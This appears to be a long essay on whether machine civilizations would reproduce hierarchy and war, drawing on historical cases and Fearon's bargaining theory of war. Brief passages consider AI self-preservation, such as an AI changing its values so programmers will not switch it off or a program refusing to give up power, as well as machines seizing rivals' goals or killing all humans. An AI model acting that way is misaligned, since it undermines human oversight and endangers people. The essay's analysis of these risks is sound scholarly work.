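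In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), the philosopher Eric Dietrich argues that much ordinary cruelty, including child abuse, rape and discrimination, has evolutionary causes, so education will not cure it. People are also causing a mass extinction of other species. He proposes that we build machines with humanity's best qualities but without the drives behind these evils, and then let ourselves die out. The machines would follow our best moral theories and would not draw unfair distinctions between groups.

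Dietrich also answers the objection that machines with a purely scientific outlook would feel no awe and so would create no art or science. He thinks unsolved philosophical problems, such as why consciousness exists, would amaze them as much as they amaze us.

A much earlier step in the argument is weak, because a behaviour can have an evolutionary cause and still respond to upbringing or law. Murder rates, for instance, differ enormously between countries, and few people would attribute this to separately evolved drives. His evidence also includes the theory that rape is an adaptation or a by-product of one. He presents this as the best theory available, but many biologists and social scientists reject it.

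Foragers are a problem for the idea that drives alone produce hierarchy. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that foragers have the same tendency to dominate as other people, but that band members unite against anyone who tries. They mock or ignore a would-be chief, and in extreme cases they kill him. So people with dominance drives can live as near equals if the group is small and willing to make the effort. Boehm's account gives no reason to think that equality comes naturally once nobody is in charge.

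A position can give its holder power even if the holder has no drive to dominate. Suppose a thousand programs share a data centre and one of them schedules everyone's access to the processors. The others will learn to describe their work in whatever way gets it approved. They may also start bringing the scheduler their disputes, because its decisions take effect. After a year it could have more say than any other program. Whether it became a lasting ruler would depend on what happened when the others tried to replace it. A human scheduler might resist out of pride, while a program might hand over its passwords as soon as anyone asked.

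This suggests that structure better explains why powerful positions exist, and motives better explain why the people who hold them are hard to remove. If so, Dietrich's redesign would probably do more to prevent permanent castes than to prevent chains of command. It would also have to work very reliably, because a single program that refused to give up power could dominate all the programs that gave it up on request.

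Dietrich writes that harming others is only "normally" wrong, because even his improved society would probably contain some bad or defective machines, and the rest would have to deal with them. Somebody would need the authority to decide which machines were defective and the means to stop one that disagreed. The others could give this job to a permanent police force or choose a new panel by lot for every case. Either way, a machine judged defective would have to obey, even if it thought it was working perfectly.

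## What past revolutions and abolitions changed

Acemoglu and Robinson chose cases such as the American South because an economic system had persisted there. A fair test of whether transitions leave hierarchy and violence in place also needs cases where people set out to destroy a hierarchy, or where an old practice seems to have ended for good.

### The French Revolution

Within five years of 1789, the French revolutionaries had abolished nobility, ended the dues that peasants owed their lords, seized the Church's land and executed the king. The best-known argument that something important survived all this is Alexis de Tocqueville's, in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*. He argued that the monarchy had built France's centralised administration, which politicians of his time praised as an achievement of the Revolution.

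In most of the country, he reports, a royal official called the intendant ran each province long before the Revolution. Nobles still held the title and honours of governor but had no power. The intendant was typically a young man of humble birth from another province, and the government could dismiss him at will. He assessed the main tax parish by parish, controlled the mounted police, directed road building and decided how many militiamen each parish had to supply. John Law, who had run the kingdom's finances, said he could never have believed that thirty such men governed France.

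As Tocqueville notes, the first outbreak of the Revolution destroyed this administration. Elected councils ran the new departments for several years. Then in 1800 Napoleon put an appointed prefect in charge of each department, and the prefects did much the same work as the intendants. The return of the arrangement after it had disappeared is better evidence of an underlying cause than its survival alone would be. But it doesn't show that any large country needs central control, because Napoleon knew the old system and needed taxes and soldiers for a war he was fighting.

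Tocqueville writes that central administration was the only part of the monarchy's political constitution to survive the Revolution, because no other part could adapt to the new society. On the five questions about institutional change, the formal rules changed greatly, and the state took over enforcement from the lords' courts. New people held the highest positions. Peasants gained from the end of feudal dues, while the Church and many nobles lost. Only the work of the central administration stayed much the same, and even that had been changing before 1789. Tocqueville thought that the intendants of 1780 directed more and oppressed less than those of 1740, although they held the same posts.

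But organised violence increased. The wars of 1792 to 1815 killed millions. In 1793 the republic introduced mass conscription, which gave France much larger armies than its kings had usually raised. Tocqueville suggests that people put up with conscription partly because they were used to the royal militia, which also drew young men by lot.

### German territories under French rule

French armies took these reforms into parts of Germany, where several old rulers had a chance to undo them after Napoleon's defeat. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) treat this almost as an experiment, comparing eight territories that came under French rule, for between 3 and 19 years, with eleven that did not. The French chose where to expand for military and ideological reasons, so the researchers assume they did not pick places that were about to grow anyway.

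In the occupied territories, the French introduced equality before the law, abolished what was left of serfdom, let peasants buy their way out of feudal landholding and ended the guilds' power to decide who could practise a trade. The researchers had no income figures, so they measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. Their basic equation is

*u*ⱼₜ = *d*ₜ + *δ*ⱼ + *α*ₜ*i*ⱼ + *ε*ⱼₜ.

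Here *u*ⱼₜ is the urban share in territory *j* in year *t*, *i*ⱼ is the number of years of French rule, *d*ₜ represents whatever affected every territory that year, *δ*ⱼ represents the territory's permanent features, and *ε*ⱼₜ is the unexplained remainder. The important coefficient, *α*ₜ, is the extra urban growth since 1700 associated with each year of French rule.

For the thirteen territories west of the river Elbe, *α* is about zero in 1850 and 0.63 in 1900, so nineteen years of French rule went with an urban share about 12 percentage points higher by 1900. Because Prussia and Baden introduced similar reforms without French rule, a second method estimates the effect of the reforms themselves. It uses French rule to predict how long each territory had the reforms, then uses that prediction to explain urban growth. By this method, each year with all four reforms in force raised the urban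 share by about 0.29 percentage points, so thirty years would raise it by nearly 9.

These estimates are fragile, as Acemoglu and colleagues partly admit. The benefits are statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. In the main version, a joint test of the three dates after 1800 falls just short of the usual 5% standard (*p* = 0.053). It falls far short (*p* = 0.46) if small territories count as much as large ones.

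Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, object that many of the reform dates are wrong. They correct 31 of 57 and drop the abolition of serfdom as a separate reform, because serfdom had practically disappeared from much of Germany before Napoleon. On their dates, the average reform had been in force by 1850 for 32.8 years in the occupied territories, 28.5 in the unoccupied west and 32.0 in the east, differences so small that they could hardly explain much. They also say that only 5% of Germans lived under French occupation for more than six years, but this seems to be a slip, since their own population figures give about 14%. Their rival explanation is coal, which several regions began to produce on a large scale shortly after 1840. Acemoglu and colleagues had already found similar estimates when they left out the coal-rich Ruhr, though this does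 not account for coal elsewhere.

The most damaging criticism, made by Edwards in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?* (2021), is that the usual margins of error are unreliable with only 13 or 19 territories. Using a method designed for small numbers, he finds that the effect of nineteen years of French rule could be anything from a loss of 33 percentage points to a gain of 41, and he concludes that the data are uninformative. In more detailed data on 447 Prussian counties, the apparent benefit of French rule disappears once he accounts for western Prussia already being ahead. Fourteen of Prussia's sixteen industrial regions around 1800 were in the west.

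I think the critics have the better argument about growth, at least for now. But the growth of towns is weak evidence about rank, since an industrial city can be just as unequal as a feudal estate. The fate of the reforms after 1815 is more relevant. Where the old dynasties returned, as in Hanover and Brunswick, they tried to restore much of the old order. In the Rhineland, people who had prospered under the French laws fought to keep them and succeeded. In the first version of the study, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009) interpreted the Revolution as destroying the institutions that supported the old elites' power. If so, it worked best where it also benefited new groups who could defend the change.

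A hierarchy could also persist long after its formal abolition. Prussia abolished serfdom in 1807, but Edwards writes that it took until about 1850 to free serfs from forced labour and from their landlords' courts. Kopsidis and Bromley disagree with Edwards about whether equality before the law survived in Westphalia. They say that Prussia never brought back the old legal order there, while Edwards writes that landlords in most of Prussia outside the Rhineland regained the right to judge their former serfs' disputes and kept it for decades.

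### When slavery ended

Under slavery in the British Caribbean, an owner could sell a person, punish her and claim her children as property. In 1833 Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery for about 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean. It paid their owners £20 million, roughly 40% of a year's government spending, and paid the enslaved nothing. From August 1834 enslaved people over six became "apprentices", who had to work for their former owners up to 45 hours a week without wages. Owners could no longer flog workers on their own authority, but they could ask a magistrate to order a punishment. After protests in Britain and the colonies, apprenticeship ended in 1838, two years early for field workers.

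The effects of abolition in the British Caribbean depended largely on how much land was available. In Jamaica, many freed people bought or occupied small plots in the hills, and sugar production fell sharply. Barbados had almost no spare land, so planters could require families to work for the estate to keep their houses. In Trinidad and British Guiana, planters brought in workers from India under contracts that usually lasted five years, and courts could jail those who failed to work. More than 400,000 Indians went to the British Caribbean under such contracts before the system ended in 1917.

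The end of legal slavery greatly changed the rules governing labour and how they were enforced, but coerced labour continued. A Barbadian worker in 1840 could still lose her home for refusing to work, but nobody could sell her children. Indian workers had far less freedom than their recruiters had promised, but their contracts ended. Planters kept their land and much of their power over workers, and their estates went on producing sugar for export.

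Haiti is a harder test because the enslaved people themselves overthrew the slaveholders. The French colony of Saint-Domingue held nearly half a million enslaved people when they rose in August 1791, and by 1794 France had accepted abolition. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who became the colony's ruler, gave it a constitution in 1801 that banned slavery forever. He also ordered plantation workers back to their estates. They received a quarter of the crop but could not leave without permission, and army officers, many of whom had become managers of the estates, enforced discipline. When workers rebelled in 1801, Louverture crushed the revolt and had his adopted nephew, General Moïse, shot for supporting it.

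Louverture kept forced plantation labour after abolition because he expected France to try to restore slavery and needed sugar and coffee exports to pay for an army. France invaded in 1802. Haiti defeated the invasion and declared independence in 1804, but its early rulers kept forced plantation labour for much the same reason. In 1826 President Boyer's Rural Code still bound workers to estates, but the state could not enforce it. By then most Haitians farmed their own plots, and the country had almost stopped exporting sugar.

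Haiti's old planter class was gone, and eventually so was most of the forced labour. Rule by army officers lasted, and so did a small elite that lived on trade and taxes. Haiti is probably the best evidence here that people can destroy a hierarchy from below, but it also shows how the threat of war can lead the victors to rebuild part of it. Liberia's settlers may have copied the society they had left, whereas Louverture's regulations were partly a response to danger. A group of machines that feared its rivals might face a choice like his, though it would have less reason to coerce its members if they were willing to do the work anyway.

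### Equality among foragers

Boehm's account of foragers is the main reason to doubt that hierarchy has existed in every human society. If it had, the revolutions above would at most have replaced one kind of hierarchy with another. In an earlier survey of 48 small-scale societies (1993), Boehm called their arrangement a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the group as a whole dominates anyone who tries to rise above it. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari routinely insulted a successful hunter's kill. One man told him that this stopped young hunters from thinking of themselves as chiefs.

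It is much less certain how common this equality was among our ancestors. The foragers whom anthropologists have studied are an imperfect guide to earlier ones, because many lived on poor land that farmers did not want and traded with more powerful neighbours. The fishing peoples of North America's northwest coast also lived on wild food, yet they had nobles, commoners and slaves. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow argue that early societies tried many arrangements, and that some moved between hierarchy and equality with the seasons. Even in Boehm's bands, the equality was mainly among adult men.

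The graves at Sungir in Russia are about 32,000 years old. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the historian Ian Morris describes bodies there in costumes covered with thousands of beads made from animal bones and teeth, beside mammoth tusks that somebody had spent hundreds of hours straightening. He says that if the graves dated from 2000 BC, archaeologists would automatically identify a great chief and his family. Such finds are rare, and a lavish burial doesn't prove that anyone obeyed the dead person while he was alive. Still, these finds make it risky to claim that all humans lived as equals before farming.

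The weaker claim, that some societies have kept would-be rulers in check for long periods, is well supported and is enough to refute the idea that every human group has a command hierarchy. But it is weak evidence about groups of millions. Foragers can see who is trying to dominate, have similar weapons, and can walk away. Machines might find it easy to watch one another, but whether they could leave would depend on who controlled the computers they ran on.

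### Whether a society can give up war

The anthropologist Margaret Mead argued in a 1940 essay, *Warfare Is Only an Invention—Not a Biological Necessity*, that people learned to make war, as they learned to write or to hold trials by jury. Her main example was the Inuit. They had fights, murders and quarrels over wives, but she thought they had no idea of one group organising to fight another. Some peoples with equally simple societies, such as the Andaman Islanders, did have war. She inferred that neither human nature nor the growth of states makes war inevitable. In her view, people go to war because they know of it as a way of dealing with certain situations, and they will stop only when they invent a better one.

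Mead overstated her example. Later research described raids and planned battles among the Inuit of northwest Alaska, although other groups, especially in the central Arctic, seem to have had little or no war. Her argument requires only one society that had violence without war, so it may still hold. Designers could leave a drive for war out of machines, but if war is instead an invention that anyone can learn about, as Mead argued, AI systems trained on human writing have already learned about it.

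In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), the political scientist John Mueller argued that war between developed countries was becoming unthinkable, as duelling and slavery, both once respectable, already had. In 1800 a British gentleman who refused a challenge to duel risked his reputation, but by 1900 anyone who issued one would have looked ridiculous. Duelling ended even though people still felt anger and pride. On Mueller's account, many Europeans thought war noble until the First World War made that view hard to defend.

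One weakness of the analogy with duelling is that a man who ignores a challenge keeps his house, but a country that ignores an invasion may cease to exist. One side can therefore keep war going after everyone else has given it up. Slavery is a closer comparison, since abolition often required force, but the Caribbean cases show that an institution can become illegal while something like it continues. Mueller also thought that nuclear weapons made little difference to the peace after 1945, which many scholars dispute. If fear of nuclear weapons kept the peace, then states still rely on the threat of war and have not given it up in the way that gentlemen gave up duelling.

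Scholars also dispute whether war has declined at all. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that almost every kind of violence has fallen over the centuries. By his figures, yearly battle deaths worldwide fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people during the Second World War to almost 30 during the Korean War and less than one in the early twenty-first century. No two great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War. Pinker attributed the decline to stronger states, trade, democracy and wider sympathy, among other causes.

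Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, asked whether the long peace could be luck. In a 2018 paper he analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the chance that a large war kills more than *x* people is proportional to *x* to the power −0.53, so wars above a given death toll are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that toll. A few enormous wars therefore account for most of the deaths, and decades without one are little evidence that the peace is more than luck.

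The absence of a world war since 1945 could be luck. If wars on that scale start at random, on average once a century, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*t*/100), which is about 45% for 80 years. That chance falls to 5% only after about 300 years. Clauset ran more careful simulations using the whole record of wars, and he estimates that the pattern since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck.

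This doesn't show that nothing has changed, because a test that needs another century of data would miss a real decline. Pinker can reply that he never relied only on the count of wars, and that changes in trade, law and public attitudes make a real decline more likely. That reply is reasonable, but it makes his case depend on those explanations being right.

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, raised a different objection in *Only the Dead* (2019). He argued that dividing war deaths by world population can make war seem rarer just because the population has grown. The world had nearly four times as many people in 2000 as in 1900, so a war that killed the same number of people would have a death rate just over a quarter as high in 2000. He measured how often states used force when they had an opportunity, and how deadly their wars were for the populations that fought them. He found no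 general decline over two centuries, although states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended.

Pinker's measure is more useful for estimating a person's chance of dying in a war, but Braumoeller's seems more relevant to whether war persists as an institution, and it provides little evidence that states are abandoning war. Still, two centuries without a general decline don't prove that one is impossible. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and no longer plan to fight each other.

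Ending war might also do harm. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, calls war evil but argues that it created large cooperative societies, because societies that could not hold together lost to those that could. He imagines aliens who stop all wars between states. He thinks this would be wonderful at first, but with nothing to eliminate dysfunctional states, elites would enrich themselves, people would stop cooperating with them, and society would eventually collapse into fighting between small bands. His remedy is peaceful competition, such as that between companies, where employees of a company that fails can find other jobs.

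This thought experiment assumes that a society improves only under threat of elimination, but states also copy successful neighbours without any war. In a machine civilization, whoever ran a group of programs could also test rival ways of organising it in simulation and discard the worse ones. They would still need a reason to keep testing once no rival could punish them for stopping.

### Energy, armies and equality

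In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris tries to explain both inequality and violence by the way people capture energy. He argues that this determines which kinds of society work best, and that values tend to follow. Foragers use perhaps 5,000 kilocalories per person a day, including fuel. They have little to own or inherit, so they disapprove of political and economic inequality, but they tolerate a fair amount of violence. Farming societies can reach about 30,000 kilocalories. They need people to do hard, organised work on land that someone has to defend, and most come to regard kings and lords as natural. Modern Americans use over 200,000. Industrial societies depend on educated, mobile workers and large markets, and Morris thinks this is why they favour democracy, accept moderate differences in wealth and strongly disapprove of violence.

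The theory explains the broad sequence fairly well and suggests why abolitionists had more success after 1800 than before. But it rests on only three stages, and each has exceptions, such as ancient Athens, a farming society that was a democracy. Morris allows for variation, but each exception he explains by a local cause makes the theory less useful for predicting what a particular society will do.

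He is cautious about using it to predict the future. On his index of social development, societies gained about 900 points between the ice age and the present, and if recent growth continued they would gain about 4,000 more in the next century. He told 80,000 Hours that this would probably end humanity as we know it, and that we don't know what to ask about such a world. He compares us to a turkey that is fed well for 300 days, concludes that every day will be fine, and is killed on Thanksgiving. We can avoid this mistake only if we know why the past pattern held.

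An author on an online forum has nevertheless extended the theory to a world in which AI does all the work. The author expects extreme political and economic inequality, closer to that between gods and mortals than to anything in history. Poor countries could not catch up because nobody would need their labour, and the rich could defend their property with robots. People might return to what Morris calls the "Old Deal", the farming-age view that some have a duty to command and others to obey. The author expects fewer large wars, because trade and fixed borders are more efficient, but perhaps more small-scale violence, because killing someone who has a backup copy would do less harm. The author is least sure of this last prediction.

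A reader objected that the Old Deal rested on kings needing peasants to feed them and fight for them. A ruler with machines would have no such reason to keep human subjects. The author accepted this and answered that most of the analysis would still hold if the subordinates were AIs. But if the lower ranks do no work that the upper ranks need, the pressures Morris describes in farming societies cannot explain why lower ranks would exist at all.

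In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed that inequality tends to be lower when a larger share of the population fights. Athens needed thousands of poorer citizens to row its warships, and they had a vote. Medieval rulers relied more on armoured horsemen, whom only the wealthy could equip. Mass armies returned after 1793, and the vote spread over the following century and a half. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised mass armies for the world wars raised taxes on the rich much more than others did. They think governments that conscripted poor men came under pressure to make rich men contribute their wealth.

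The theory fits the timing less well in earlier centuries. Archers, pikemen and guns had ended the dominance of heavy cavalry by about 1500, but most European countries did not become democracies for another three or four centuries. Prussia and Russia conscripted huge armies without giving their soldiers much say in government. A need for soldiers seems to give ordinary people leverage, but they may not be able to use it.

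If robots replaced soldiers, people would lose that leverage. Sceptics doubt that rulers could do without consent even then. They point out that armies often win wars and then fail to control the countries they occupy, because a hostile population can sabotage mines, roads and power lines. Others reply that a ruler who wanted only the minerals could guard them with machines and ignore everyone else. The sceptics accept that a ruler willing to kill or expel the population would not need its consent.

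Both theories predict fairly clearly that people's political equality would be in danger if they were still alive but nobody needed them. They predict much less about a civilization that contains only machines. The mass-army argument could still apply if a machine ruler depended on many independent programs, but only if they could refuse orders and so bargain as the Athenian rowers did. Morris's theory covers three human stages, so it would have to be extended to explain what labour, if any, a machine economy must persuade or force others to do. The forecast of fewer large wars does not depend on his theory. It assumes that rational parties avoid wasteful fights, but humans have fought wars despite the waste.

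### What changed and what lasted

The table applies the five questions to the main cases. For western Europe since 1945, the institution is war between its countries.

| Case | Rules | Enforcement | Holders | What it does | Winners and losers | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1789–1815 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Central administration, conscription, war |
| Rhineland under and after French rule | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | An economic lead that predated the French |
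| Hanover after 1815 | Only for a time | Only for a time | Old dynasty returned | Little at first | Little at first | Guilds and landlords' rights, for some decades |
| British Caribbean, 1834–1917 | Yes | Yes | Planters stayed | Little | Partly | Large estates, pressure to work on them |
| Haiti, 1791–1826 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not at first, later yes | Yes | Military rule, a small elite |
| Western Europe since 1945 | Yes | Partly | Yes, through elections | Armies mainly deter outsiders | Yes | Armies, and nuclear weapons in two countries |

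## What war is, and whether rational machines would fight one

Even highly rational machines might fight wars, although war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. People have started many wars after weighing the costs carefully, and some of their reasons would apply to any agents that bargain without a ruler above them. To judge whether machines would have such reasons, we first need to know which of the ways they could harm one another would count as war.

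### Which conflicts are wars

Organised war is sustained, coordinated destructive force between groups that recognise no common authority able to stop them. A murder isn't war, because it isn't a conflict between groups. Police use coordinated force, but they act for an authority that can normally stop both them and the people they arrest. If a gang grew strong enough to hold a city against the army, policing would become civil war. A firm that ruins a rival by taking its customers isn't at war, because it uses no destructive force. Burning down the rival's factory would be sabotage, and it would become war only if the two firms kept attacking each other and no government could make them stop.

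The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, defines war more broadly, as any large-scale, violent, sustained conflict that someone fights to achieve a goal. By his definition, a single superintelligent agent can be a party to a war. It seems reasonable to let "group" include a single mind that controls many bodies, since its enemies would face an army either way. If a machine killed all humans in an afternoon, before anyone could resist, neither definition would count that as a war, because there would have been no sustained conflict. So a forecast that machines won't fight wars doesn't imply that they will be harmless.

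Backups make it harder to say what counts as destruction. Suppose one group of programs deletes 10,000 running copies belonging to another group, which restores them from backups an hour later. The victims lose an hour of work and memory, so this is closer to vandalism than to a massacre. But if the two groups did this to each other every day for a year, and the ports and power stations they ran kept failing, they would be at war even though every program survived. How much of its ability to act each side loses would be a better measure of such a war than the number of deaths.

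Destroying hardware is an easier case, because a bombed data centre is lost just as a bombed factory is. Even so, it isn't war if an authority can stop it. If two groups of programs rent space in a building whose operator can cut off their electricity, an attack by one on the other's processors is a crime that the operator can end.

Forcibly rewriting a rival's goals may destroy nothing physical. Suppose group A breaks into group B's computers and changes every program there to work for A. The programs all keep running, but none of them pursues B's goals. I count this as destructive force, because B has lost everything it could have lost in a conventional war. The struggle is a war if B resists for months, but more like a coup if A succeeds within a second.

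An AI might also change its own goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that it could gain by doing so if other agents can partly observe its utility function, a formal statement of what it values. For example, an AI that cares only about making paperclips might start to care about its programmers too, so that they don't switch it off. The paper also describes a villain who can read an agent's goals and threatens to destroy everything it values unless it adopts new ones. The paperclip maker would be making a deal, and an agent that gave in to the villain would be surrendering to a threat of force, but neither would be fighting a war.

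### Why war is a puzzle

A conflict is a war partly because no authority can stop the fighting, but that does not explain why anyone starts one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) points out that nothing prevents states from using force or from reaching a settlement. Since war destroys lives and resources, both sides would be better off agreeing to the eventual outcome without fighting. A rational explanation of war has to show why they do not reach such an agreement.

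Suppose A and B must divide 100 units of something, such as computing capacity. If they fight, the winner takes everything, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 is better for both than fighting. In general, if A's chance of winning is *p*, and the losses from fighting equal a fraction *a* of the prize for A and *b* for B, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is *a* + *b*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

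Fearon assumes that there is one true chance of victory, that neither side likes to gamble with everything it has, and that the two sides can divide the prize. He doubts that many wars happen because a prize is truly indivisible. Rivals can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another or draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that wars over indivisible things result from commitment problems, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. Two countries could toss a coin for a holy site, but the loser might then fight for it anyway. Machines would probably have even less trouble dividing things, since electricity and processor time can be split into very small amounts.

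### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.4. A then expects 70 units from a war and B expects 50. Together they demand at least 120 units, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. This happens whenever the gap between their estimates (here 0.4) is larger than their combined costs (here 0.2).

Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate. If A and B disagree, they must have different information, and they could avoid a costly war by sharing it. Fearon argues that they may not, because each side gets a better deal if the other overestimates its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how good the Japanese army had become. They could not simply announce this, because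 the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely.

War can also occur when both sides agree about the odds but one doesn't know how costly the other would find the fighting. Suppose A knows it would win with probability 0.6 but not whether war would cost B 10 or 30, and A can make one final demand. If A asks for just under 70, B accepts in either case. If A asks for just under 90, B accepts only if its cost is 30, and otherwise they fight a war worth 50 to A. The larger demand is better for A on average if there is more than an even chance that B's cost is 30. B could tell A that its cost is 10, but it would have reason to say so even if its cost were 30. A can therefore reason correctly and still end up in a war it hoped to avoid.

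In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example, A makes the same demand however much a war would harm B, so whether war follows depends on that harm, the one thing A couldn't know. If Gartzke is right, we may learn from this theory what would make wars among machines more frequent, but not which of their disputes would end in war.

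### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even if A and B know everything about each other, they may fight because A is about to become stronger. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 before they divide the prize. A will then refuse anything less than 80, so B will get at most 20. War now is worth 30 to B, so B attacks. Both would do better than fighting now if A promised to take only 65 and leave B 35, and A would be willing to promise this. But A would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger, and B knows that. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war of this kind.

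A could try to compensate B in advance, and Fearon's full model shows when this works. The prize arrives in instalments, and A decides how to divide each one as it comes. Suppose the whole series is worth 100 today and each instalment is worth 90% as much as the one before it, because it comes later. The first is then worth 10, and A can offer B all of it. But from the next period on, fighting would be worth nothing to B (0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0), so A could keep everything. B therefore chooses between a peace worth 10 and a war worth 30.

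Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be A's chances of winning before and after the change, *δ* the value of the next instalment relative to the present one, and *c* the cost of war to B, counted in instalments. B attacks if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.21 and the right side is 0.01. If A's chance rose only to 0.65, the left side would be slightly negative, and A could keep the peace with generous concessions now. The danger of war is therefore greatest when a power rises a long way in one step.

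A large advantage from striking first also makes peaceful agreements hard to keep. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. A then needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 45, which together exceed the 100 available. Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage has rarely been enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. Among machines the advantage might be larger if an attacker could disable the other side's computers before they responded, although backups in distant places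 would reduce it.

Some prizes also make their owner stronger. Goldstein mentions the Golan Heights, high ground from which an army can threaten the land below. Computing capacity is probably like this for AI systems. A group that gave up a tenth of its processors to settle one dispute would be weaker in the next, so it might expect further demands and fight rather than concede the first.

### Incompatible commitments

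Researchers on AI conflict have extended Fearon's list. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers agents that always choose whatever has the highest expected value for them. He argues that, apart from a few cases he finds implausible, they would fight in ways that harm all of them only because of private information, inability to commit to a peaceful deal, or miscoordination. His argument that the list is complete is informal. He also discusses agents whose preferences mean they lose little from conflict or even want it.

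Miscoordination can occur even if both sides know the odds and the costs and can make binding promises. In the original dispute, any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than war. Suppose each side must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to commit irrevocably to a tough demand. A can insist on 68 and B can insist on 48. The table shows what each would receive, with A's result first.

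| | B insists | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | War, worth 50 and 30 | 68 and 32 |
| A stays flexible | 52 and 48 | 60 and 40 |

A does better by insisting unless it thinks B is more than 80% likely to insist, and the same is true for B. Two careful agents could each estimate that likelihood at 50%, insist, and go to war. If each insisted 80% of the time, neither could do better by changing its behaviour, and they would fight 64% of the time.

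A side that commits first and proves it to the other does better still, because the other will then accept 32 or 52 rather than fight. Each side therefore has a reason to commit as early as possible, perhaps before it has learned much about its rival, which researchers call the commitment races problem. Being good at making commitments doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that rewrites its goals so that it would hate giving in to blackmail, and convinces potential blackmailers that it has. This would protect it from anyone who had not yet decided to threaten it, but not from an agent that had already bound itself to carry out its threats.

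### Preferences that make conflict cheap

War hurts both sides, but a spiteful agent also benefits from the harm it does. Suppose A and B each count every unit the other receives as a loss of half a unit to themselves. In the original dispute, A will now reject anything less than about 57, and B anything less than about 37. The bargaining range shrinks from 20 units to about seven. If each minds the other's gains as much as it values its own, the range disappears.

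Clifton thinks an agent is unlikely to see no downside at all to conflict. Milder spite, or a taste for risk, could still make the other causes of war more dangerous by leaving fewer acceptable deals. Training can reward spite even if designers never ask for it. For example, if developers keep whichever trading program finishes ahead of its rivals, they will favour one that gives up one unit of profit to cost each rival five. Scoring each program on its own profits would remove that incentive. Clifton also worries that AI systems that learn people's preferences from their behaviour might copy an aggressiveness that those people would disown on reflection.

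### Whether machines could bargain better than people

Machines might overcome some of these problems with abilities that people lack. An AI could prove how strong it is or how it will behave by letting its rival inspect a copy of it. If it had a weakness it needed to hide, both sides could send copies to examine each other and report back only what was needed for a deal, as citizens and rulers do with the sealed "safes" in Hanson's emulation society. Sometimes the ability to offer proof is enough to get agents to reveal their strength. The strongest would prove theirs, the next strongest would do the same to avoid being taken for weaker ones, and eventually only the weakest would have nothing to gain by doing so.

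Rivals could also build a joint successor, an AI system whose only goal is to carry out their treaty. If A were about to grow stronger, the successor could take charge of the disputed units and ensure that B got its 35. But the successor would have to remain strong enough to resist A, and A would have to allow that. A successor that could enforce the treaty on both rivals would be a common authority, at least for that dispute, so it would prevent war partly by ending the conditions that make war possible.

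Clifton gives several reasons why such remedies might fail:

- **They may come too late.** AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors.
- **They may cost too much.** An agent that took time to make itself more transparent could fall dangerously far behind its rivals.
- **They may be impossible for very complex agents.** The only way to find out how willing a huge civilization is to fight might be to run expensive simulations of it, and even then its rival might not be sure that it had disclosed everything.

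Partial improvements in machines' ability to make commitments could make peace less likely, because an agent whose threats are slightly more believable may make more of them, and so carry out more of them.

Two agents may still make incompatible commitments, because they may commit before they can communicate. Making commitments conditional is a partial remedy. An agent could bind itself to demand 68 but add that, if the other side's demand is incompatible, the two should bargain again. They might also disagree about the rules for that second round, so they could agree in advance on a third. If each round independently had the same 64% chance of failing, all three would fail about 26% of the time.

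Another proposal would make the clash itself less destructive. Suppose A and B agree beforehand that whenever their demands would lead to war, they will instead draw lots for all 100 units, with A having a 60% chance of winning. They would bargain as before, but a clash would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B instead of 50 and 30. Researchers call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement because it makes nobody worse off, however the bargaining goes. The two sides also don't need to agree on which split is fair.

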